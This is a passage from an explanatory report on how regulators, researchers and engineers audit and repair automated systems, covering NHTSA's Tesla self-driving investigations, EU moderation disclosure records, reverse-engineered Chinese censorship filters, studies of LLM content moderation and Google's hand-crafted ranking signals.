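Tesla could fix the rolling stop by disabling the function, and its engineers could confirm from the code that no other condition would turn it back on. When Tesla fixes a network by retraining it or adding another network, NHTSA has to rely on tests and what happens afterwards.

In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a parked car with a phone. Its *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, all without injuries. In two of them, the system drove through a snowy parking lot without detecting that snow was blocking its cameras. In another, a car did not yield to the arm of a garage gate.

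Tesla sent owners six updates, four of which dealt with blocked cameras. Another, in February 2025, used a new network that works out which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, to improve the response to moving gates. One in November added detections from a separate network. NHTSA's summary doesn't include incident rates before and after any of the updates. The agency closed the case because incidents were minor and rare, occurring in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions. It stated that closing the case did not mean it had found that no defect existed.

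NHTSA used complaint counts to judge an earlier repair. From late 2021, drivers reported that their cars braked suddenly on open highways, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Tesla released two firmware updates in early 2022 to address this. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026.

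The decline is large, and the updates probably contributed to it. But NHTSA noticed that complaints had coincided with a recall, media coverage and the opening of its own investigation. If publicity encourages people to complain, complaints can fall as it fades even if the fault remains. The counts cover only cars from 2021 and 2022 and are not adjusted for how far people drove.

Repairs made for one location are even harder to judge. A car that now waits at the red light in Joppa may not wait at a similar intersection in another state. The Go program KataGo learned to resist particular versions of an attack but still lost to new ones, so success on the reported cases is weak evidence that training has removed the underlying fault. Testers would need to try many other intersections, including some left out of training.

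NHTSA's December 2025 request included violations at railroad crossings. In August 2026, a driver using version 14.3.7 said the car had failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). One driver's account can't show whether such failures have become rarer, but it suggests that the updates since December had not eliminated them.

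### Faults in the older software

Tesla's written code also had serious faults. In February 2023, a year before ordinary customers received version 12, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. According to Fortune (2023), the cars could behave unsafely at intersections, sometimes driving straight from a turn-only lane or failing to stop completely, and did not always follow speed limits. NHTSA received complaints about the same lane error in 2025, but the 2023 recall shows that the network did not introduce it.

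The 2023 recall was also less straightforward than the one for rolling stops. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) records that the agency identified concerns in four kinds of road environment and asked Tesla to file a recall. They then met many times to discuss over-the-air improvements. Tesla had hundreds of thousands of lines of readable code, but nobody had designed these faults, so there was no single function to switch off. The rolling stop was an unusually easy case, and comparing only that recall with the later investigation would exaggerate how much auditability was lost when the network replaced the code.

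Tesla's engineers can no longer trace a wrong turn to written conditions and edit them, as the developers of Stockfish's old evaluation could. NHTSA's files don't show how often Tesla's engineers did this before, or how long it took.

### Missing crashes and confidential answers

An investigation starts with faults that somebody reported. The 58 incidents in the October 2025 file amount to about two for every 100,000 cars, but this is not a failure rate. Many drivers who correct a mistake never report it, and some of the cars may rarely be driven with FSD on. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged, which would let it calculate rates per mile for the incidents it knew about.

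Crash reports can be late or missing. NHTSA began an audit in October 2025 because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). In the low-visibility case, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency concluded that some might be missing. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the most violent crashes may leave the least data.

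The public can also read far more of NHTSA's questions than of the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (August 2025) stated that one of Tesla's responses on low visibility had no public version because the company had requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked for similar protection for data on 22 reported crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further fatal crashes in NHTSA's records in November 2026, but redactions limited what they could learn about them.

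In September 2026 a petitioner alleged to NHTSA that Tesla's Robotaxis, which drive without a supervising driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and sent three video links as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 cars are involved. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition.

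## Disclosure records and outside tests of content moderation

Social media platforms in the European Union have to disclose more to the public than Tesla does. When a platform removes a post, it must give the user a reason and send a copy of that reason to a public database. Researchers can analyse these records, and they can also test a moderation system from outside by reverse-engineering an app or by sending sample posts and seeing which ones it removes.

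Automated moderation is a deciding component whenever it removes a post that no person has checked. Platforms have built it mainly with keyword lists, trained classifiers and, more recently, language models that apply a written policy.

### One post, three filters

Suppose someone posts "If Dad burns the turkey again, I'm going to kill him."

A keyword filter with "kill" on its list removes any post that contains the word. The platform can see which word triggered a removal and replace it with a narrower phrase, such as "kill you". Anyone who has the list can also predict that "I'm going to strangle him" will get through if "strangle" isn't on it.

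A trained classifier gives the post a score between 0 and 1, as the spam model did. If the score is 0.64 and the platform removes posts above 0.7, the post stays up. The classifier is never given the platform's policy. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) explains that such models mostly learn from posts that people have labelled according to the policy, and that this extra step introduces inconsistencies. A platform that decides to ban jokes about violence has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

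A language model receives the post along with written instructions, for instance "Remove threats to harm a specific person. Allow obvious jokes and exaggeration." It answers that the post can stay because the writer is exaggerating about a family dinner. The platform can change the rule by editing a sentence, and the user can get a reason in plain language. OpenAI claims this cuts the time for a policy change from months to hours. But billions of weights still determine how the model applies the instructions.

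Wisniak found hardly any public information about which platforms use language models for moderation. Meta said in February 2024 that it had begun testing them and was using them to remove posts from the human review queue when the posts were very unlikely to break a rule. Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores comments, is being withdrawn, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms replacing it with language models.

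### Complete keyword lists from Chinese apps

Some Chinese apps filter messages on the user's own device, so the keyword list has to be inside the app or in a file it downloads. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues reverse-engineered four popular live-video apps, YY, 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua, and extracted 17,547 different keywords.

The code showed what each of YY's three keyword lists was for. A word on the first list produced a warning about financial scams, and a word on the second appeared as asterisks. If an outgoing message contained a word on the third, the app dropped the message. For words on the second and third lists, the app also sent a server the sender, the recipient, the keyword and the whole message. Users got no explanation when a message was dropped, but outsiders could identify exactly which word had caused it.

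The lists would have been misleading without the code. Sina Show's downloaded file contained 2,709 keywords, but the app used only the 888 in one category. The researchers found a rule in 9158 that few testers would have guessed. It replaced all the English letters in any message that had six or more of them.

Researchers who can't get the list of blocked words have to test words they suspect, so they find only the ones they think to try. Others compare posts that disappeared with posts that stayed up. One well-known study of that kind concluded that Chinese censors mainly target calls for collective action and often tolerate criticism of the government. But the extracted lists contained many words critical of the government. The lists also had little in common with one another, which suggests that the authorities give general directions and each company writes its own list.

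With the complete lists, researchers could also follow changes over time. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) tracked the lists on YY, Sina Show and 9158 for a year. The Open Technology Fund, which supported some of the researchers, put the total at 19,464 keywords by October 2016. Comparing two versions of a list shows which words an update added or removed, though not who asked for the change.

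According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, companies that offer generative AI in China must still keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which they don't publish. One likely reason for using keyword lists is that they give firmer control. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that training a language model to avoid forbidden subjects is too unreliable for companies that must meet strict censorship rules.

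### Testing WeChat from outside

Knockel and colleagues could not extract lists from three other video apps, which filtered messages on company servers. WeChat, China's most popular chat app, filters images on its servers too, so Citizen Lab researchers had to work out its method by sending pictures between accounts, as *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) describes.

The researchers already knew that WeChat had two ways to identify a forbidden image. It could read any text in the image and look for blacklisted words, or compare the image's appearance with a blacklist of pictures. Both took several seconds, too long for a live chat. The researchers then changed a forbidden image's metadata, which doesn't affect how it looks, and sent it. The image arrived, but when they sent the same file again seconds later, WeChat blocked it.

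The explanation was a hash index, a list of file fingerprints. Changing any part of a file changes its hash. WeChat immediately blocks an image if its hash is on the index. Otherwise, it delivers the image, runs the slow checks afterwards, and adds the hash to the index if the image fails.

The researchers confirmed this by using a known weakness in MD5, a common hash function, to make two image files with the same hash. One showed the late dissident Liu Xiaobo and the other showed Citizen Lab's logo. After they sent the first, WeChat blocked the logo too. Nothing about the logo was sensitive, so the shared hash must have been the cause.

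This also exposed a mistake in Citizen Lab's earlier work, which had found that WeChat blocked far fewer images in group chats than on Moments, its social feed. The researchers had sent many of the images only once, and the first copy always got through. In the new test, WeChat blocked 107 of 111 forbidden images in both group chats and Moments, and 36 were also blocked in chats between two people. Each forbidden image the researchers sent also added a hash to the index, so testing changed the filter. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) later showed that files sent between accounts registered outside China add to the censorship of Chinese accounts in a similar way.

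WeChat's filter relied on blacklists that employees of its owner, Tencent, could presumably read, but outsiders could not because the lists were on a server. Some of the opacity that people blame on machine learning comes from secrecy, and a platform that returned to keyword lists could keep those secret too.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Machine learning can also make the verdict on a post depend on random choices made during training, and even the platform's engineers may not notice. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier for toxic posts 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that made clearly more errors than a widely used public model. The other 35 were about equally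 accurate, but for roughly 30% of posts, at least two of them gave opposite verdicts.

That figure includes posts on which only one classifier disagreed with the other 34. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary feed, because the test sets contained posts that researchers had collected for being hard for classifiers. Gomez and colleagues therefore also calculated how often two randomly chosen classifiers disagree about a post. This rate is about 6% when one of the 35 disagrees with the rest, and 51% when they split 17 to 18. Gomez and colleagues judged the average rate too high to ignore.

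Suppose the classifier from one training run scores the turkey post 0.64 and the classifier from another scores it 0.74. With a threshold of 0.7, whether the post stays up depends on a number that nobody chose for a reason. An engineer can't discover this by examining the classifier in use, and has to train others and compare them. Keyword filters don't have this problem, because two filters with the same list always agree.

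Human moderators also disagree with each other, so some inconsistency predates the classifiers. But the classifiers also disagreed on posts where all the human reviewers had agreed. In one dataset, they disagreed on 38% of posts about race, compared with 20% of posts that were misogynistic or hostile to men.

Gomez and colleagues compare such a classifier to a judge who sometimes flips a coin. They argue that the classifier conflicts with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on speech only if a law provides for them, though they acknowledge that the treaty mainly binds governments. A platform could reduce the problem by having several classifiers vote, but it would have to run them all.

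### A written policy for a language model

Language models can now apply a platform's policy better than some systems already in use. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows results for 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which the researchers considered harmful. F1 combines the other two columns and is high only if both are high.

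| System | Flagged posts that were harmful | Harmful posts that it flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Bluesky's system, which combines classifiers and human moderators, missed most harmful posts but flagged no harmless ones. Gemini found far more of the harmful posts, but almost half of the posts it flagged were harmless. The sample had only about 27 harmful posts, so a few different verdicts would change these figures noticeably.

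The policy did affect the models' decisions. When given detailed rules as well as short descriptions of each label, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 rose by up to 25%. Between 95% and 96% of decisions stayed the same as the amount of detail changed. But most ordinary posts are harmless under any version of the policy, so the few decisions that changed may have included many of the disputed ones.

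Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues used the rules of Hive, the company whose software applies six of Bluesky's labels. A plain-language policy helps outsiders only if the platform publishes the version the model receives.

Wording can affect results in ways policy writers don't intend. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested smaller models with the same question in three forms: the original, a version with reworded instructions, and a version that swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag".

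| Model and test set | Error | Original | Reworded | Letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | False alarms | 97% | 49% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | Misses | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | False alarms | 26% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | Misses | 6% | 6% | 46% |

When the letters were swapped, Gemma went from flagging too much to missing almost half of what it should have flagged, although the policy was the same. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was much steadier. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may be less sensitive, but a platform would have to test its own model to find out.

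A user who writes in a less common language may also get a different verdict under the same written policy. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), some newer moderation models cover as many as 119 languages, but much of their training data is machine-translated from English. When researchers had language models assess text in 28 languages, the models struggled with harm that depends on context, such as subtle insults.

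If a platform rents its model, the model's behaviour may also change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested how companies restrict their chatbots' answers, which is related to moderating posts. The restrictions changed over time without documentation. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. If a similar change affects a model that moderates posts, comparing two versions of the platform's policy won't reveal it.

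### What a statement of reasons contains

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to send a statement of reasons to any user whose content it restricts. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to submit these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Each statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground and how the user can contest the decision.

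Suppose a classifier removes the turkey post. The entry in the database might look like this (the example is invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms of service |
| Category | Violence |
| Explanation | "This content violates our rules on violence" |
| Link to the rule | (empty) |
| Detected automatically | Yes |
| Decided automatically | Fully |
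| Where it applies | European Economic Area |

The user learns that the platform judged the post to be violent and that no person made the decision. The statement doesn't include the word "kill", the score, the threshold or the version of the classifier. The user can guess which word was responsible, but guessing the cause would be harder if the post were a ten-minute video.

Platforms often leave out even the rule they applied. *LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 131 million statements from November 2023. In 99.8% of them, platforms based the decision on their own terms of service rather than the law, and 99.9% of those statements had no link to the terms. The descriptions of the facts were also usually too vague for users to tell which part of their content broke the rules. A keyword filter could supply that detail, as could a language model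 that quotes the passage it flagged. The vagueness is therefore partly the platforms' choice, and the form makes it easy. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms can meet the formal requirements with minimal information.

### What 439 million statements show

The largest of these studies, Papaevangelou and Votta's *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), collected 439 million statements that eight platforms submitted in the database's first four months, between September 2023 and January 2024. The number of statements per monthly EU user differed greatly between platforms.

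| Platform | Statements | Per 1,000 monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 235.1 million | 1,881 |
| Facebook | 95.8 million | 370 |
| Pinterest | 72.7 million | 586 |
| YouTube | 22.1 million | 53 |
| Instagram | 11.2 million | 43 |
| Snapchat | 1.4 million | 14 |
| X | 0.6 million | 5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.05 million | 1 |

TikTok submitted almost 400 times as many statements per user as X. TikTok's users may post more that breaks the rules, its rules may be stricter, or it may report more of what it does. The database doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

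Papaevangelou and Votta conclude that platforms made the vast majority of the decisions automatically, but they give no overall percentage. One would be hard to trust because some platforms' submissions to the database conflict with what they reported elsewhere. X reported to the database that people made all its decisions, each on the day someone detected the problem, while its own transparency reports described automated tools. It also submitted only 466,000 statements for a period in which its own report counted more than two million actions. According to Tessa and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram reported no fully automated moderation in the database, though they reported a lot of it elsewhere. These three platforms submitted about a quarter of the statements.

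More than 99% of the decisions applied across the EU or European Economic Area. Automated decisions were usually fast, and cases that people detected took longer. In France, where TikTok relied more on people, the median delay was over 30 days.

The entries contain neither the post nor a link to it, and none of the eight platforms gave the post's language. An outsider can count removals for violence but can't check whether any of the posts were violent, or whether a platform makes more mistakes in Dutch than in French. Papaevangelou and Votta note that the statements justify decisions but don't explain how the platforms made them.

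The database also makes mistaken account bans hard to find. Tessa and colleagues explain that it has no field for actions against accounts, so platforms enter them under "other" and describe them in free text. If a faulty classifier banned thousands of people in one day, a researcher might see an unusual number of entries but would have trouble identifying them as bans, let alone wrongful ones.

Tessa and colleagues propose two checks. The first would compare the database with each platform's transparency reports, which could catch contradictions like X's. The second would rely on the right of regulators and approved researchers to request platform data under the Act. They would reconstruct the statements from the actual posts and compare them with what the platform submitted. But researchers who have requested data describe slow, vague replies and restrictive conditions.

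### Appeals and independent reviews

A user who contests a decision can get it corrected without understanding the filter. The platform also learns about mistakes from appeals, but the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many mistakes it makes. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 users appeal and 8,000 win. The platform has reversed 40% of the appealed decisions but only 0.8% of all its removals. The true error rate could be much higher than 0.8% if wrongly treated users often don't appeal, but it will be far below 40% if people appeal mainly when they have a strong case. Some platforms don't say in their transparency reports whether users can appeal, as Tessa and colleagues point out.

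An independent review of a sample avoids this problem. Majumdar and colleagues judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, chosen evenly from nine labels, and considered about 16% of them safe. They also judged the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to these and considered about 35% harmful. They could measure both kinds of error because Bluesky publishes its posts and labels. The EU database covers far more decisions, but outsiders can't review any of them this way.

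A successful appeal doesn't show what went wrong. If a keyword filter removed the turkey post, the platform can find the word that triggered it and check every other post removed for that word. With a classifier, the platform can restore the post and add it to the training data, but it can't list the other posts removed for the same reason, because there may be no single reason to search for.

### Whether the stated reason is the cause

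When a language model moderates content, the policy is readable and the model explains each decision. The explanation is useful if it describes what determined the verdict, but two studies give reasons to doubt that it always does.

Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported each decision. One model, Gemma, never cited about half of the 177 rules, and 40% were cited by neither Gemma nor Qwen, another model. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to the posts in the test. When the two models agreed on a post, they cited similar rules. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions.

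The models may disagree because they consider different rules decisive, as two lawyers might, or each may reach a verdict first and then cite a rule that fits. An auditor could test this by deleting the cited rule and running the model again. Suppose a model keeps the turkey post and cites the exception for obvious jokes. If the auditor removes that exception and the model still keeps the post, now on the grounds that it threatens nobody in particular, the exception wasn't needed for the verdict. A probe might show that the model had recognised a joke, but not that this affected its decision.

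Chance and Chang changed the instructions in a similar way. They used 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Eight moderation systems classified each use as reclaimed or derogatory, and five also produced free-text explanations. One prompt only described the task, while the other also defined the two kinds of use.

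No system reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered, and the definitions changed their reasons more than their verdicts. A platform that improved its definitions might therefore get more convincing explanations for much the same mistakes. A new explanation could also be a clearer account of the same cause, so the reasons aren't necessarily false, but a well-argued reason is weak evidence that the model followed the policy.

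Specialised moderation models can be even harder to steer. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy, it still did much worse than the general model it was built from. An auditor could test whether a model follows the written policy by giving it contradictory policies. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses one policy that removes only explicitly dehumanising posts and another that removes anything possibly offensive. If a crude insult gets the same verdict under both, the written policy isn't determining the verdict.

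### Legitimacy and human rights

In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) argues that accuracy is too narrow a goal because people will never agree on the right answer in hard cases, such as whether a nude image is newsworthy. US Supreme Court justices dissented in 26 of the court's 43 free-speech cases over twenty years. Huang's goal for all cases is legitimacy, meaning that users have grounds to accept the platform's power over them. A platform earns legitimacy in easy cases by making accurate, fast and transparent decisions, and in hard cases by justifying its decisions properly and giving users a chance to take part, for instance by commenting or appealing.

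On this view, language models are most useful for picking out hard cases, explaining decisions and helping users respond. A model's explanation doesn't prove what caused the decision, and neither does a judge's written opinion, but people can argue with both. A user who is told that the turkey post broke the rule on threats can reply that it was a joke.

Huang also suggests that a language model could write explanations for decisions made by older classifiers. Aspromonte and colleagues built a similar system that matches statements of reasons from Booking.com, LinkedIn and Reddit to passages in each company's terms. It helps a user find the rule but, as they acknowledge, can't explain why a particular post was a problem, because the database doesn't include the post. A platform that used such a system to explain a classifier's removals could give a fluent reason for a decision that depended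 on a random seed. The user could still appeal, but might be less likely to suspect a mistake.

Legal reasons also have force because courts are expected to apply them again in the next similar case. A moderation model that changes its verdict when someone swaps two letters in the prompt doesn't treat similar cases alike. Consistency therefore matters even to someone who cares more about legitimacy than accuracy. Outsiders can test it without the model's weights if the platform lets them submit examples.

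In *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation, warns that most platforms use language models built by other companies, so a handful of models influence what people can say on many sites. Protest and dissident speech is often underrepresented in these models' training data. Using the same model everywhere would avoid some of the disagreement that Gomez and colleagues found, but a protest video that the model misjudged could then be removed from every platform. ECNL sees the most promise in procedural uses, such as sorting difficult cases for human moderators, speeding up appeals and finding systematic errors, and the most danger in letting the models remove posts on their own.

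## What engineers say about keeping hand-written rules

Disclosure records show what a system decided, but seldom why its engineers built it that way. Some Google engineers have had to explain their choices for a court. In October 2020 the US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in web search. The court ruled against Google in 2024 and chose the remedies in September 2025. How Google ranks web pages mattered because the two sides disputed how much competitors would gain from its records of users' searches and clicks.

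### "Google knows what to fix"

Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim defended hand-written ranking in a call whose notes became a trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Google ranks pages by combining signals, which are measurements that count for or against a page, such as how well its words match the query. Kim said engineers had hand-crafted almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank, which are learned. His reason was that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

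"Hand-crafted" had a loose meaning here. Engineers choose a curve, often S-shaped, to convert a measurement into a score, and then decide where the curve should rise. In the extreme case, someone looks at the data and picks the midpoint. For most signals, engineers use regression to fit the curve to data such as users' clicks and human raters' judgements. Many of the numbers therefore come from data, as the weights in the spam model do. But people chose the shape of each curve and the measurement it converts, and they can plot the curve to inspect it.

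The Justice Department published the notes but didn't take part in the call. The participants were Kim, Google's lawyers, economic consultants and James Allan, a computer scientist who was Google's expert witness. The notes are an unnamed writer's summary of what Kim said. Google was then resisting a proposal to make it share search data, and the argument that competitors could use such data to copy its signals appears repeatedly in the notes. Presenting the signals as the product of long and careful engineering helped that argument. Kim also had a personal stake, having spent years on one of the main signals and started the team that measures page quality.

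### Comparing two results

Three weeks earlier, Allan and the lawyers had held a similar call with Pandu Nayak, who headed search quality at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak searched for Allan's name and university and opened an internal debugging tool. It listed the ten results with each one's total score and its score on each top-level signal. An engineer can also compare any two results signal by signal.

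Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of simpler signals, of which Google has more than 100. Google designs signals to be monotonic, so that raising a given signal always moves a page in the same direction.

Suppose a simplified search engine uses only three signals (the formula and numbers are invented):

score = 3 log₂(match) + 2 log₂(quality) + log₂(clicks)

Someone searches for the symptoms of an illness. Page A, from a site that mass-produces low-quality articles, ranks above page B, from a hospital. An engineer compares the two pages.

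| Signal | Page A: value | Page B: value | Page A: points | Page B: points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the query | 16 | 8 | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Quality | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Clicks | 32 | 8 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Total | | | 21 | 20 | +1 |

Page A wins by one point. The quality signal already strongly favours page B, the hospital's page, so the engineer looks at the clicks and finds that page A has been at the top for months. People click more on whatever is at the top, so the click signal has been raising page A's score because of its position. The notes on Nayak describe a real case of this fault in an early signal, which an engineer corrected by accounting for position. If the same correction reduces page A's clicks from 32 to 8 and leaves page B's unchanged, page A loses two points and the hospital's page moves ahead, 20 to 19.

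The click signal is monotonic, so the engineer knows before running any test that lowering a page's clicks can't raise its score. The engineer also knows that each halving of clicks lowers the score by exactly one point, whatever the page's match or quality, because the formula adds the signals together. A neural network given the same three numbers might score some pages higher when their clicks fell, much as some learned row estimators predicted more rows for a narrower condition.

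The engineer can't tell from the formula whether the correction improves search overall, because it also changes page scores for countless other queries. Google tests such changes on fixed sets of queries. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak gives the example of a set of 15,000, for which human raters have already judged most of the results. Engineers can run these tests with little or no approval, and a chart shown in court listed 616,386 of them. Like Stockfish's test games, these tests measure only how well a change works.

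### How far Google trusts its learned models

Google did adopt neural networks for ranking when they made results much better. Nayak told the court that Google's early ranking systems used little machine learning because engineers wanted to understand what caused failures. That changed in 2015 with RankBrain, which he said improved search more than any other launch he could remember. RankBrain can adjust the scores of the top 20 or 30 results. DeepRank, added later, uses the language model BERT to judge how well a page fits a query. RankEmbed converts queries and pages into lists of numbers and looks for pages whose numbers are close to the query's, so it can find relevant pages that lack some of the query's words.

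Nayak was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" of exactly what. Google therefore uses the models' outputs only as additional signals, which it balances against others such as page quality. Nayak testified that turning everything over to deep learning would make ranking "very hard to control".

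Nayak was testifying in defence of his employer, but Google's staff had given much the same reason in an internal presentation in 2019. On one slide, they wrote that Google was not turning ranking over entirely to deep learning because it was "Still a black box, various protections to limit model". They wrote this for colleagues the year before the lawsuit, so it is better evidence of what they believed than anything they prepared for the trial.

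Google also had reasons unrelated to understanding the models. RankBrain took too much computation to run on hundreds or thousands of pages per query, so signals that needed less had to narrow the list first. Another core system, Navboost, counts which results users clicked for each query over the past 13 months. Former Google engineer Eric Lehman testified that it "is not a machine learning system" but a big table, according to Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* quotes an email in which Lehman predicted that deep learning might be slow to take over because such tables were much larger than any model of the time and held a great deal of knowledge. An engineer can look up a page's clicks in the table, but it doesn't record why people clicked.

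Google has tried to make the learned signals more readable. Its engineers found they could break DeepRank's output into parts resembling traditional signals, and that combining these with the traditional signals improved results. Kim mentioned a version called eDeepRank that does this for transparency, but he knew few details. Neither set of notes includes the share of DeepRank's score that the readable parts reproduce. Pálsson and Björnsson tried to measure the equivalent share for Stockfish's network.

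According to the 2025 notes on Nayak, RankEmbed can perform poorly on rare queries. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which relies partly on Nayak's 2023 testimony, states that it particularly helped with them. Both may be true if RankEmbed finds useful extra pages for rare queries but ranks them badly by itself. The opinion also states that RankEmbed gave better results than earlier models after training on a hundredth of their data. The judge ordered Google to share some of the user data behind RankEmbed and its click tables, but not the models or signals built from it. He was deciding how to restore competition, so he didn't need to determine whether hand-crafted signals are easier to repair.

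Google was already shifting toward the newer parts of its system. In 2023 Nayak said that DeepRank was taking over more of RankBrain's work. By January 2025, according to the notes of his call, Google was rethinking search "from the ground-up", including retrieval and ranking, with a larger role for language models. The trial record ends in 2025, so it doesn't show how much of the ranking in late 2026 still depends on signals that engineers can plot and adjust.

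### Whether the signals really are easier to repair

Kim contrasted Google's signals with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He said Microsoft used machine learning to build very complex ranking functions, which made it hard to locate faults and work out how to fix them, and that deep learning had made this worse. The notes don't record how he knew this. When a government lawyer asked Nayak about Microsoft, he said he had never worked there and could only guess at the details of its system. He had heard that Microsoft used a lot of machine learning, but not that it used more than Google between 2015 and 2017. Neither engineer gave an example of a fault at Microsoft that had been hard to fix.

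Testimony like this is good evidence of why people made a design choice. Kim's reason agrees with Nayak's and with the 2019 slide, and Google engineers gave a similar reason for preferring readable code in their data-centre scheduler. But engineers could be wrong that readable rules are easier to repair, as the long-undetected faults in the Linux scheduler might suggest. To test this, someone would have to put comparable faults into a hand-crafted ranking system and a learned one, then measure how long engineers took to fix them and how many other results got worse.

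*AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) provides some of the material for such a test. It collects 770 real bugs from 105 AI software projects and documents how to reproduce them. Researchers could use it to measure how well people and tools repair AI systems, but it contains no matching set of faults in hand-written heuristics.

### Rules on top of models

Engineers who run learned systems often add written rules to them. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers responsible for models in use at companies working on chatbots, self-driving cars, finance and other products. In an earlier version of the study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), eight of the engineers said that reacting to a fault in a model often took a long time, so they looked for faster ways to restore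 service. They kept old versions of models as fallbacks and put layers of heuristics over the current ones. One team, for instance, filtered the output of an anomaly-detection model with rules based on knowledge of the field.

Such layers bring back the "pipeline jungles" the engineers complained of, where filters, checks and data conversions pile up around a model over the years. These interviews predate most of today's systems built on language models, but newer studies describe similar difficulties in finding faults.

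For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers about debugging. The interviewees often traced bad results to badly formatted input data, and some relied on print statements and tables of failures more than on specialised tools. One found that a model was especially poor at recognising names that seemed to come from a certain ethnic group, and retrained it after finding more data containing such names. The study can illustrate how repairs happen, but four interviews are too few to show how common any method is.

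Logs don't always help. *XAgen* (2025) reports interviews with 12 people at one multinational company about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. All 12, including two with little AI expertise, said the interfaces and logs were hard to learn to use. One estimated that a newcomer would need a week just to install the software and get started.

A much larger study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), shows how companies limit agents they can't fully predict. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 described systems in use or in pilot tests. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had fixed the order of the agent's tasks in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's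 coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each task but can't skip or reorder them. Some teams whose agents could change other systems ran rule-based checks before any change took effect.

The teams told Pan and colleagues that they had deliberately given up some capability in exchange for control. They also avoided training their own models, partly because they would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier released a new version. Even without such training, an upgrade could break a working agent, so some teams kept running the old model alongside the new one.

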